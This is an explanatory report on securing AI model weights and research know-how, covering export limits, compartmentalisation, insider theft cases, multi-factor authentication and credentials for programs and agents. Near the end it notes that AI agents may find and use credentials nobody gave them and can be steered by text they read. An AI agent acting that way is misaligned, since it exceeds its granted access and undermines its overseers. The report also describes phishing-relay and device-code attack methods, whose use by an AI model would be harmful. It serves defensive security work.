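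The thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4, which would take a quarter of the space. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities if the model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts process each piece of text. In either case, 50 accounts would need just 5 months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the effective size is no more than a tenth of the actual size, and preferably less.

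| Share of a 1-terabyte file that the thief needs | One account | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1,000 months | 20 months |
| A quarter | 250 months | 5 months |
| A tenth, the most RAND advises assuming | 100 months | 2 months |
| A sixteenth, if 4-bit weights and a quarter of the model both suffice | 62.5 months | 1.25 months |

The individual quotas conflict with another of RAND's examples, a limit on total output of less than 1% of the weights' size per year. Fifty accounts using their full quotas would export 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a 1-terabyte model. A developer therefore needs a cap on the total as well as on each account. At 1% a year, stealing even a tenth of the file would take ten years.

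At SL4, RAND moves the limit from software into hardware, for example by using low-bandwidth cables, and applies it to every continuous outgoing connection from the protected area. At RAND's example rate of 5% a year, copying the whole file would take 20 years and copying a tenth of it would take two. A thief can't get around the limit by stealing more credentials, because a cable's capacity doesn't depend on who is logged in.

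The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and that developers could introduce them without much harm to legitimate work. Others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Judging by the figures above, the limits look strong against a thief with one or two accounts, but individual quotas look weak against an intruder who can take over dozens.

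How much an export limit disrupts research depends on what researchers need to export. Test scores take up almost no space, but activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it processes text, take up a lot. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte values per layer would produce 2 megabytes of activations per token, so a limit of one gigabyte a month would cover 500 tokens, or about 375 words. Researchers could avoid this problem by analysing the activations on the protected server and exporting only the results, if their tools run there.

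### Why code and methods are harder to confine

Output limits do little to protect a training method that fits on a page. In a July 2026 RAND report on such know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of stealing it and define five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Most of the 44 also threaten weights. The report adds six that are specific to know-how, including drawing information out of an employee in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and exploiting former employees.

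Four properties affect how hard a method is to protect: how complex it is, how many people need it, where they record it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the way a product behaves. Even a very valuable method can be easy to steal. The transformer's attention mechanism, on which most modern language models depend, is compact enough that someone could have leaked it in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

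Under RAND's SL2, weights stay on servers, so a stolen laptop won't contain them. A developer can't confine its methods to servers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make *compartmentalisation* their central principle. The developer divides its research into compartments, such as model architecture and data processing, and people see only the compartments their work requires. They illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, whose team chooses training data. She needs to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on that data.

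Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At ISL1 the company has good login security and encryption, but any employee who logs in can open any team's repository, so one stolen account exposes every team's methods. At ISL2 the recipe team's leader sends Dr Chen a summary of the part she needs. Someone who steals her account can read the summary but can't open the recipe team's repository.

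At ISL3 this custom becomes a formal system. The owner of the recipe compartment authorises a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company's software logs the transfer. Someone who requested material from one compartment after another would trigger an alert. At ISL4 two people must approve the transfer, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and Dr Chen's copy carries a unique marker that would identify her as the recipient if the copy leaked. At ISL5 the two teams work in separate secure facilities, and she does not know who is on the other team. Staff carry the summary across on removable media under a two-person rule.

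Compartmentalisation is easy in this example because Dr Chen needs only a summary, but researchers often do not know in advance which details will matter. The report acknowledges that ISL5's ban on working in more than one top compartment is particularly hard on AI research, which often combines ideas from several areas. It predicts that ISL3 will impose noticeable constraints, and that ISL4 and ISL5 will change how an organisation works.

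The report drew on 20 experts, who largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. At the higher levels, they disagreed about whether strong measures were worth the disruption, though they generally did not deny either the disruption or the security need.

AI tools can undermine compartments that work well for people. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show a researcher material she isn't allowed to open. Unless the assistant's permissions match those of the person using it, one compromised account could again expose several teams' methods.

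A developer can choose different levels of protection for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. Strong protection for methods requires adequate protection for weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

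### People with valid access

Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's systems between May 2022 and April 2023. He did not have to steal a credential to do this. The material concerned the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, and prosecutors said he uploaded the pages to his personal Google Cloud account. According to his 2024 indictment, he copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

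MFA would not have stopped Ding, because it would only have confirmed his identity. An output quota designed for weights would not have stopped him either, because 2,000 pages of plain text come to roughly 6 megabytes, less than 1% of RAND's monthly quota of one gigabyte. Narrower roles might have let him open fewer documents, but an engineer needs many of the documents about the systems he works on. Blocking or reviewing uploads to personal accounts would have been a more direct defence.

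A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of espionage but upheld the trade secret convictions. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Chhabria found that the theft had been "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

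On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

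Google's controls did not prevent Ding's theft, which went on for about 11 months and which the judge considered disorganised. Ding's sentence is also relevant to deterrence. RAND suggests that developers at SL3 tell employees that any tampering with sensitive files will be aggressively prosecuted, but Ding's prison term was about one year, when the maximum for a single count of trade secret theft is ten.

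RAND's other measures against insiders at SL3 include background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report that found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. Reporting is therefore worth encouraging, but it would probably miss most cases.

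Contractors and suppliers widen the group of people with valid access. In April 2026, people used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. They did not have the model's weights, but they got around the limits Anthropic had set on who could use it.

A contractor's account needs the same restrictions as an employee's and should expire by the end of the contract. Under RAND's SL3, no third-party service has access to weights, and suppliers whose staff or software could reach other sensitive material must have security comparable to the developer's. This second requirement is demanding for a company that relies on many small contractors.

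### How many people need access to the weights?

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless developers aggressively reduce the number of authorised people, for example to the low tens. Others said such a reduction was not necessary, feasible or justified.

A simple calculation supports the first group. Suppose that each authorised person has a 1% chance per year of betraying the company or losing control of an account. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one person does so is 18% in a group of 20 and 63% in a group of 100. If an approval rule means the attacker needs two people, the chances fall to about 2% and 26%. The 1% is an assumption, and the risks are not independent, since one phishing campaign or malicious package can affect many colleagues at once. Even so, the calculation suggests that approval rules work much better in a small group.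 A developer can also screen and monitor 20 people more thoroughly than 100.

Reducing the number of people who can access model weights has practical drawbacks. People who debug training runs, study a model's internals or adapt it to new chips may need to work with the weights, and a company needs people with access on nights and holidays. If too few people have access, staff may share accounts or press for exceptions, and either would make access logs less reliable. The few who still have access would also become more attractive targets for bribery and extortion.

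The official number of people with access can also be misleading. A list of 20 researchers may leave out the administrators of the identity provider, staff at the cloud company, and everyone who can start a job with permission to read the weights. A developer that shortens its list without counting these people may have improved security very little.

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code through the output-limited interface, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights. Only the last figure is close to the low tens. If the 100 interface users each had a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, they could together export a 1-terabyte model in 10 months, which is another reason to cap total output.

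Separate limits for different groups seem better than one number for everybody. Much of the disagreement then depends on whether the interfaces prevent copying. Where researchers still use tools that let them read the full weights, each of them can in effect make a copy, so the argument for cutting that group to the low tens of people is strong.

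## How does multi-factor authentication work, and how much theft does it prevent?

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) aims to keep a thief out of an account even when he has the password. It requires two different kinds of proof, one of which can be a fingerprint or another physical trait instead of a password. Two passwords don't qualify, because a fake login page can collect both.

The second proof usually comes from a device. Methods differ in how the device shows the login system that the right person is holding it, and only some protect against fake websites. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current rules on all of them. The rules bind US federal agencies, and companies can follow them voluntarily.

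### Codes, prompts and number matching

With text-message codes, the login system texts a random number to the user, who types it in. NIST requires the code to have at least six digits and expire within ten minutes. Because the code goes to a phone number rather than a particular phone, an attacker who persuades the mobile operator to move the number to a new SIM card receives the codes. Codes sent over the phone network are the only method NIST classes as "restricted". An organisation that uses them must warn its users, offer an alternative and plan for when NIST stops accepting them.

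An authenticator app avoids the phone network. When the user sets it up, the app and the login system agree on a secret, *K*, usually through a square barcode that she scans. Both can then calculate the same code independently:

code = last six digits of *F*(*K*, *t*)

Here *t* is the number of 30-second intervals since a fixed date, and *F* is a function that nobody can practically reverse to find *K*. The login system needs a copy of every user's *K*, so an intruder who steals those copies can generate every user's codes.

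Push approval replaces the code with a phone prompt to approve or refuse the login. NIST no longer accepts it in this simple form, because attackers can wear users down with repeated requests, as happened at Uber. Number matching fixes this by showing a number on the login page that the user must type into her phone. A user who did not start the login has no number to type. NIST requires six digits here too, and rejects designs that let the user pick from a short list, since she might guess correctly. Some widely used apps have asked for only two digits, which is below the NIST minimum but still stops most accidental approvals.

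Number matching is no better than codes or simple prompts against a fake login page that relays everything to the real site, because the fake page can display the real number. Temoshok and colleagues attribute the weakness to manual entry, because a number copied by hand is not tied to the connection on which it is used. Making codes expire sooner barely helps, since a relay takes seconds.

### How a security key checks the site's name

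Security keys tie each login to a domain name. Before the first use, the researcher registers her security key with the identity provider, which sends its domain name and a random number called a *challenge*. The security key generates a new pair of cryptographic keys for that name, keeps the private key and returns the public key, which the identity provider stores with her account. The security key can also return a signed statement of its make and model, called an *attestation*, so that a company can refuse models it doesn't trust. A thief who copies the identity provider's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

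At each later login:

1. The identity provider sends a new challenge.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the key, together with the name of the site it is connected to.
3. The key looks for a private key that it made for this name. If it has one, it waits for the researcher to touch it and, in stricter set-ups, for her to enter a PIN.
4. The key signs the challenge and the name, and the browser returns the signature.
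5. The identity provider checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it has just sent and that the name is its own.

In simplified form, the reply is

signature = Sign(*private key*, *H*(*site name*) + *H*(*challenge*, *page address*)),

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint, and the plus sign means that the key joins the two fingerprints together. Because every challenge is new, a recording of an old login is worthless.

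Suppose the researcher opens a fake page whose name differs from the real one by a single letter. The attacker's server starts a login at the real site, receives a challenge and forwards it to her browser. The browser gives her security key the name of the fake site. The security key has never made a private key for that name, so it cannot sign the challenge. Even if faulty software made it sign, the signature would cover the wrong name and the identity provider would reject it. If the attacker then corrected the name, the signature would no longer match the data. The researcher does not have to notice anything, which meets NIST's requirement that phishing resistance work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant".

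The check depends on the certificates that websites use to prove their names. An attacker who obtained a fraudulent certificate for the real name, and could also redirect the researcher's traffic, would pass it. NIST therefore considers *channel binding* more secure, because the signature covers an identifier of the encrypted connection. A signature that the researcher makes on her connection to the attacker is then invalid on the attacker's connection to the real site. US government smart cards use channel binding.

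Requiring a touch keeps malware on a laptop from silently using a security key that the owner has left plugged in. But most security keys have no screen, so the owner can't see which login her touch approves. Malware could send its own request when she expects one.

*Passkeys* use the same protocol, but the private key may be on a phone or laptop or in a password manager. Many passkeys synchronise through a cloud account so that someone who loses her phone can still log in, but a thief could also reach the private key through that account. NIST requires two-factor protection for such accounts and bars synchronised passkeys from its highest assurance level. An AI developer has another reason for caution, because the account may be an employee's personal one, which the company does not control.

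### Command-line logins to a cluster

Researchers usually reach a cluster from a terminal, where no browser checks the site's name, but SSH can still require the same kind of proof. Since 2020, OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, has supported private keys held on a security key. The laptop stores only a file that helps the security key find or rebuild the private key, and the file is useless without the security key. The login node can require a touch and a PIN.

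Channel binding prevents an attacker from relaying a login that uses an SSH signature. The signature covers an identifier that both ends calculate when they set up their encrypted connection. A fake login node has one connection to the researcher and a separate one to the real node, with different identifiers, so it cannot use her signature to log in to the real node.

Hardware-held keys would have made the key files on login nodes much less useful to the intruders who moved between supercomputers in 2020. They protect less well if researchers use *agent forwarding*, a feature that lets a login node request a signature from the researcher's laptop when the researcher connects onwards to another machine. An intruder with administrator rights on the node can send requests too. The researcher must touch the hardware key to approve each request, but may do so without thinking when opening several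 connections.

Many companies use short-lived certificates instead. The researcher types a command, her browser opens, and she logs in to the identity provider with her security key. A company server then issues an SSH certificate that the login nodes accept for a limited time, such as eight hours. Kubernetes tools can obtain their tokens in a similar way. This lets the company enforce its login rules in one place, but the certificate and its private key are commonly files on the laptop, and a thief who copies both can use them until the certificate expires. The company can prevent this by keeping the private key in hardware, where it can't be copied.

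Some command-line tools offer a *device code* login for machines without a browser. The tool displays a short code, and the user enters it at the identity provider's website from another device. An attacker can use this to defeat a security key. He starts the login on his own machine and sends the code to a researcher, perhaps in a meeting invitation. She enters it at the provider's site and touches her key, and the attacker's tool receives her token. The key's check of the site's name passes because the site is real. In February 2025 Microsoft reported that a group it associated with Russian interests had been using this trick since August 2024. A developer that issues security keys should block device code logins wherever staff don't need them.

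### What NIST and RAND require

NIST sorts logins into three *authentication assurance levels*, AAL1 to AAL3. AAL1 allows a password alone. AAL2 requires two factors, and the organisation must offer at least one phishing-resistant option. AAL3 requires two factors, phishing resistance and a private key that software cannot copy off its hardware. A security key that needs only a touch counts as one factor, so an AAL3 login with such a key also requires a PIN, a fingerprint or a password.

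| Method, used with a second factor where needed | Does it stop a relaying fake site? | Highest NIST level |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message code | No | AAL2, restricted |
| Authenticator app code | No | AAL2 |
| Simple push approval | No | Not accepted |
| Number matching with at least six digits | No | AAL2 |
| Synchronised passkey | Yes | AAL2 |
| Security key, or passkey that cannot leave its hardware | Yes | AAL3 |

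AAL2 covers methods of very different strength. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops standards for security keys, objected in comments on an earlier edition that this grouping misleads organisations into treating codes and security keys as equivalent. The 2025 edition kept the grouping but required federal agencies to make their staff, contractors and partners use phishing-resistant logins. A company that says only that it meets AAL2 may still let its engineers log in with codes sent by text message.

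The levels also limit how long a login lasts. NIST recommends a new login at least every 30 days at AAL1. At AAL2 it recommends one at least every 24 hours and after an hour of inactivity. At AAL3 it requires one at least every 12 hours and recommends one after 15 minutes of inactivity.

RAND ties its rules to the sensitivity of the action. At SL1, accounts with sensitive access need MFA, and a password plus a text message or an authenticator app is enough. At SL2, "sensitive interactions" require security keys or other FIDO-based logins. These interactions include direct access to the weights, work on code that can access them, and changes to any code or settings that affect the system's security. Users must authenticate for every such interaction, or at least when more than a short time (for example, 60 seconds) has passed since they last did so.

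RAND's rule is much stricter than NIST's for the actions it covers. Under NIST's rule, a thief who copies a session token just after an AAL3 login could use it for up to 12 hours if he kept the session active. Under RAND's rule, he would have about 60 seconds before the system required another touch. But an engineer who makes a sensitive change every five minutes for two hours would have to touch her key 24 times, and people who touch a key that often may stop thinking about why it is blinking.

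RAND's wording leaves it unclear whether a synchronised passkey meets SL2, because such a passkey follows the FIDO standards but is not confined to hardware. For weights, following the AAL3 requirement seems safer. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, also recommends phishing-resistant MFA and gives security keys as an example of the extra protection that privileged parts of a network need.

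### Measurements from Google and Microsoft

The most detailed public comparison of methods is by Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*. When a login with the correct password looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof. The researchers went back over more than 350,000 such challenges that Google had served to suspected hijackers between February and May 2018. About 300,000 went to automated bots, 50,867 to people or tools using phished passwords, and 453 to attackers who had targeted particular accounts. The prevention rate is the share of challenges that the attacker did not pass:

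prevention rate = 1 − (challenges passed ÷ challenges served)

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the place of your last login | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | No figure |
| Text-message code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Authenticator app code | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | No figure |
| Prompt on the phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Both of two attacks |

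The margins of error are in percentage points, at 95% confidence. Any second proof from a device stopped the bots, but almost a quarter of the targeted attempts got past text-message codes. Phone prompts did better, possibly because they showed the user the login's location and device type, and because text codes remained valid for longer.

The study is much weaker evidence for security keys than its 100% figures suggest. Margins of error of 25 and 28 points imply samples of only about 15 and 12 attempts. If a sample had only two targeted attacks and the keys stopped both, the true failure rate could still be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. The name check is the good reason to expect keys to resist fake sites, and the data are consistent with that but add little support.

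A challenge also counted as prevented if the attacker gave up or tried another method, and determined attackers came back. Successful targeted attacks involved one to nine challenges. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would have a 75% chance of getting past text codes (1 − 0.76⁵) and a 41% chance of getting past phone prompts (1 − 0.9⁵). These figures are rough because repeated attempts on one person are unlikely to be fully independent, but a prevention rate per attempt clearly overstates the protection against a persistent attacker.

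Microsoft researchers Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, using data from April to September 2022 on users of Azure Active Directory (now Entra ID). The researchers could not inspect every account by hand, so they used an epidemiological method for counting under-reported conditions. Specialists reviewed a set of suspicious accounts and found that 1,525 with MFA and 15,195 without it had been compromised. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate what share of the total these counts represented, and scaled them up.

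They estimated that attackers had compromised 0.0079% of accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of accounts without it. The reduction in risk is therefore

1 − (0.0079 ÷ 1.0071) = 99.22%.

This comparison is observational. Organisations that switch on MFA probably also update their software, train their staff and delete old accounts, so MFA itself may account for less than the full 99.22%. Microsoft also sells the service it evaluated.

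Meyer and colleagues' other test is more relevant to credential theft. They examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords and found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had demonstrably tried the password. MFA stopped 98.56% of the attacks. It failed in 1.66% of cases with text messages, 0.99% with app codes and 0.97% with app notifications, so the app methods failed about 41% less often than text messages. The paper gives no result for security keys.

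### Security keys at Google and Cloudflare

Company deployments provide more useful evidence on security keys than either study. Google began requiring physical keys for all staff in early 2017. By July 2018, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Google* (2018), nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees on a work account since the change. A Google spokesperson quoted in the Washington Times (2018) said more cautiously that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers". Google did not publish how many attacks it faced or how many had succeeded before, and the count would miss any undiscovered takeovers. Still, about 18 months without a known takeover is impressive for a company of that size, which both criminals and governments had reason to attack.

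Similar attacks on two companies in 2022 allow a rough comparison. In July, at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, received text messages linking to a fake login page, and three typed in their passwords. The page immediately sent the passwords to the attackers and asked for an app code, but Cloudflare's staff used security keys and had no code to give, so the attackers could not log in. Twilio, a communications company, faced a very similar attack at about the same time, and the attackers used its employees' stolen credentials to reach customer data. The security company Group-IB linked the attacks to a campaign that collected almost 10,000 sets of credentials from more than 130 organisations.

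The two companies differed in other ways, but the attackers at Cloudflare obtained working passwords and failed at the step where a security key should stop them. About 4% of the recipients there gave up their passwords, even though the company sells security services, so training alone would not have been enough.

### Do these results apply to a frontier AI developer?

Average protection rates are high largely because most accounts face simple attacks. Microsoft's annual security report for 2025 attributed more than 97% of attacks on identities to password guessing, which almost any second factor stops. If 99% of attacks came from bots, 0.9% from bulk phishing and 0.1% from targeted attackers, text-message codes would block 99.94% of all attacks at Google's prevention rates. At a company that faced only targeted attacks, they would block 76%.

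The targeted attackers in Google's data were also fairly cheap to hire. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes "hack for hire" groups that charged about $750 to break into one account and sent deceptive emails for a month or more. Even an attacker in RAND's second-lowest class can spend more than ten times as much. The data on codes are from 2018 and 2022. Since then, criminals have made fake sites that relay logins easy to rent, and AI agents can now write and adapt the deceptive messages, so codes probably fail more often today.

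An attacker needs to get into only one suitable account to breach an AI developer. If 100 engineers' passwords have leaked and Microsoft's failure rates apply once to each, the chance that the attacker gets into at least one account is 81% with text messages (1 − 0.9834¹⁰⁰) and 62% with app notifications. A method that works more than 98% of the time for each person may therefore fail to protect the company more often than not. The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent, which is unrealistic if all the engineers receive the same convincing message, but it shows why per-account percentages are a poor guide for an organisation with many valuable accounts.

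The result for security keys should carry over better, because a more convincing phishing email does not weaken the key's check of the website's name. A developer can also set rules that Google and Microsoft cannot impose on ordinary customers, such as requiring keys for every login and accepting connections only from laptops it manages. A well-funded attacker will still look for a way around the keys.

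### Weaker methods left in place

Many accounts with a security key also accept a text message or app code, in case the owner doesn't have the key with them. A fake login site can therefore display a message that the key isn't working and ask for a code instead. In August 2025 the security company Proofpoint demonstrated a more automatic version against Microsoft's Entra ID. Its relay site identified the victim's browser to the real login page as one that did not support security keys, so the page offered another method. Removing the other methods from the account stops this attack. Thomas and Moscicki's finding that no user fell victim to targeted phishing covers only people who relied exclusively on security keys.

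Services keep these alternatives because users sometimes cannot complete a login challenge. In one Google experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone when challenged. People who had chosen two-factor login passed only 67% of security-key challenges. Almost nobody who tried the key failed, so in nearly all the other cases the user had skipped the challenge or given up. Google does not let a user who fails one challenge move to a weaker class of challenge, which blocks the simplest way around them but can lock out the account's owner.

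For an employer, a second security key is a better fallback than a code. NIST encourages every user to keep at least two separate means of logging in. If an engineer loses the key on her keyring, she can fetch a spare from an office safe, and the company never has to enable text messages.

### Recovery and enrolment

Account recovery begins when a user has lost what she needs to log in, so the company has to identify her some other way. NIST recognises recovery codes the user has saved, codes the company sends her, codes sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. For an AAL2 account, NIST accepts two codes obtained in different ways, one code plus a login factor she still has, or a repeat of the identity check.

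The same rules apply to most AAL3 accounts. Someone could therefore use two codes to regain an account protected by an unphishable key, and a fake site can collect both codes. NIST demands more only if the user originally proved her identity in person at its highest identity level. The service must then compare her with the biometric sample it took at that time. A developer that wants recovery to be as strong as login has to go beyond the general rule, for instance by requiring staff to show identification and collect a replacement key in person.

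Recovery over the phone is especially risky, as the Clorox case suggests. NIST bans voice comparison as a biometric check, and a help desk agent's belief that he recognises a colleague's voice is even weaker evidence. A safer procedure is to call back on a number already on file, ask the employee's manager to confirm, and delay access to model weights for a day after any reset.

An attacker who steals a session token that works for a few hours can also use it to register his own security key, and then log in whenever he likes. NIST requires a login of suitable strength before anyone adds a device, and a notification to the owner through a separate channel. It would be sensible to require a fresh touch of an existing key as well, because an attacker may already control the open session. Attestation lets the company reject unfamiliar models of key, though an attacker can buy an approved one.

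New employees don't yet have a key to authenticate with. NIST lists interception of a key in transit to the user as a threat, so a company that mails keys to remote staff should confirm by video or in person who received each key before activating it.

### Stolen sessions and device-bound sessions

A security key protects the login but not the session token issued afterward, which is what the malware stole at CircleCI. Shorter sessions reduce the damage, but they don't help against malware that sends tokens to an attacker within seconds. Logging out of the identity provider may not help either, because each connected service manages its own session, as NIST notes. Access tokens for command-line tools and other applications can remain valid long after the user has left.

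*Device-bound sessions* apply the idea of the security key after login. When the user logs in, her browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys, preferably inside the laptop's security chip, and gives the website the public key. The website issues a session token that lasts only a few minutes. Before the token expires, the website sends a challenge, the chip signs it with the private key, and the browser receives a new token. A thief who copies the token to another computer can use it until it expires but cannot renew it, because the private key stays in the chip. A ten-minute token gives him at most ten minutes of access, compared with up to 24 hours for an ordinary session at NIST's recommended AAL2 limit.

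In July 2025, Temoshok and colleagues described the browser specification for device-bound sessions, which Google has been developing, as "emerging". Every website has to add support for it, and a developer's staff use many, including code repositories, chat systems and dashboards for training runs. If a site still issues ordinary tokens to browsers without the feature, attackers can exploit this by imitating such a browser. SSH certificates and Kubernetes tokens need separate protection. NIST also allows longer sessions where a device-bound mechanism is in use, but an organisation that adopts them loses some of the security it has gained.

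The approach does not protect a laptop that an attacker controls. Malware on the laptop can send requests through the researcher's own browser without copying the token, and the chip will keep renewing the session while she stays logged in. If the malware is already running when she logs in, it may also be able to register an attacker's public key. RAND's rule on sensitive actions helps here, because malware could read her email freely but could not open the weights until she touched her security key.

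## How do programs and AI agents prove who they are?

Programs make most of the logins in a training cluster. If a training job runs on 1,000 servers and each server proves its identity once an hour, the job makes 24,000 logins a day, too many for a person to approve with a security key. Build pipelines and AI agents also work unattended, so no one is there to approve their logins.

Giving a program a second factor does not help much. A program could calculate the codes an authenticator app would show, but an administrator would have to store the secret used to calculate them next to the program's password, and a thief who copied one would probably copy both. Programs therefore need a different kind of proof, usually evidence of where they are running and who started them.

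### Four ways for a program to identify itself

The simplest method is a long-lived secret. An administrator creates a key and puts it in a file or an environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts). This works almost everywhere, but anyone who reads the key can use it until somebody cancels it. Environment variables leak easily because each program passes them to any program it starts.

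Owners are often slow to cancel such keys. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026) reports GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, more than three years later. Owners may delay because, as the headline suggests, they don't know which programs depend on a key. GitGuardian sells tools for this problem, and its figure covers only secrets it had found.

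A secrets vault keeps keys out of code. The program asks for its key when it starts, and the vault checks the program's permission and logs the request. However, the program still ends up with a copy. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko argue in *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (2026) that a vault makes a token harder to steal but no less dangerous once stolen. They wrote this for Vercel, which sells an alternative, but the point holds for any vault that hands out permanent keys. The program also has to prove its identity to the vault. If it uses another stored key to do so, the administrator still has a stored key to protect.

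Tailscale, a VPN supplier, describes two ways to avoid giving programs permanent keys. A vault can store the permanent key and issue temporary credentials based on it, although Tailscale warns that this takes a lot of work to set up and maintain. Alternatively, a proxy like the one Tailscale sells can sit between the program and the service it uses, and insert the credential into each request. The program never holds the key, so it can't leak it, but an intruder who controls the program can still send requests through the proxy.

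Cloud providers offer a method that needs no stored secret. A server requests temporary credentials from an internal address called the *metadata service*, and the provider can identify which server sent the request. But the credentials identify only the server, not the program using them, so any job on the server can request them and receive all the server's permissions unless an administrator blocks access. Hatagale observes in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that jobs usually have this access by default, not because anyone chose to grant it.

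The last method, *workload identity*, gives each job its own identity. The platform that started the job attests to that identity by issuing a short-lived signed token or certificate that names the job. Build pipelines can use the same method. The build service signs a token that names the code repository and branch, and the cloud provider exchanges it for temporary access. The rules for this exchange have to be precise, because if the provider accepts tokens from any branch, anyone who can create a branch can get the pipeline's access.

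| Method | What a thief can copy | How long the copy works | Permissions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored long-lived secret | The key itself | Until somebody cancels it | Everything the key allows |
| Permanent secret from a vault | The key, once the program has fetched it | Until somebody cancels it | Everything the key allows |
| Server's cloud identity | Temporary credentials | Usually hours | Everything the server may do |
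| Workload identity | A token or certificate for one job | Often an hour or less | What that job may do |

Training clusters often mix these methods. Many clusters that use Slurm rely on MUNGE, a program that confirms which user sent a message. Every server holds a copy of the same secret key, so anyone with administrator rights on one server can read the key and impersonate any user in the cluster. The cluster still has this weakness even if its data store uses a carefully designed workload identity system.

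### One training job, from launch to checkpoint

The following example uses Kubernetes and a cloud storage service. The figures are invented but typical.

1. A researcher logs in with her security key and submits a job that will run under a service account created for this run. Kubernetes checks that she may start jobs there, and the admission controller checks that the job uses approved software.
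2. The scheduler assigns the job's *pods*, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs, to GPU nodes. Each node has its own credential, which it uses to ask the cluster's control interface for a token for its pod. The control interface checks that it assigned that pod to that node.
3. The control interface signs a token that names the service account and the pod. The token also names its *audience*, the service that should accept it, and expires after an hour. The node places it in a file inside the pod.
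4. The training program sends the token to the cloud provider's identity service. The identity service checks the signature, audience and expiry time, looks up what this service account may do, and returns a storage credential that is also valid for an hour.
5. The program reads its training data with the storage credential. The storage service refuses any attempt to change the data, so a compromised job can't poison it.
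6. After about 48 minutes, the node replaces the token, and the program exchanges the new one for another storage credential. Over a 60-day run, each pod receives about 1,800 tokens.
7. When a checkpoint is due, the program creates new files in the run's own folder. It can also read that folder, because it must reload the latest checkpoint after a hardware failure. It can't delete earlier checkpoints or open another run's folder.
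8. When the run ends, Kubernetes deletes the pods and stops accepting their tokens. A storage credential that the identity service has already issued still works until it expires.

A thief who copies the token at a random moment can use it for between 12 and 60 minutes, or 36 on average. But he could exchange it in its last minute for a storage credential that lasts another hour, which would extend his access to a maximum of nearly two hours. A developer who shortens one credential's life should check what a thief can exchange it for.

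Token expiry doesn't stop an intruder who stays inside the pod, because the node keeps delivering new tokens. The platform also verifies only how the job started, so a malicious package in the approved software runs with the job's identity.

The security of this arrangement depends on the private key that signs the tokens. Anyone who copies that key can make a valid token for any job, with any expiry time, and the issuing system will have no record of it.

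### Giving credentials to an AI agent

An administrator can often list the permissions an ordinary program needs because the program does the same thing every time. An AI agent decides what to do as it works, and the text it reads may influence those decisions. Many companies choose the easy solution and give the agent one account with every permission it might need.

Zandi and colleagues describe an alternative in which the agent requests a separate token for each step, such as one to read a code repository and another to open a bug report. Each token can represent either the application or a named user, which helps investigators determine on whose behalf the agent acted. The method depends on how finely each outside service divides its permissions. GitHub can restrict a token to reading a single repository, but other services may offer only broad permissions.

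Narrow tokens help only if something other than the agent decides which requests to grant. An agent that can obtain any token by asking has broad access, even if each token is narrow.

Agents may also find and use credentials that nobody gave them. The intrusion at OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026 involved both problems.

### OpenAI's shared credential and the first two alerts

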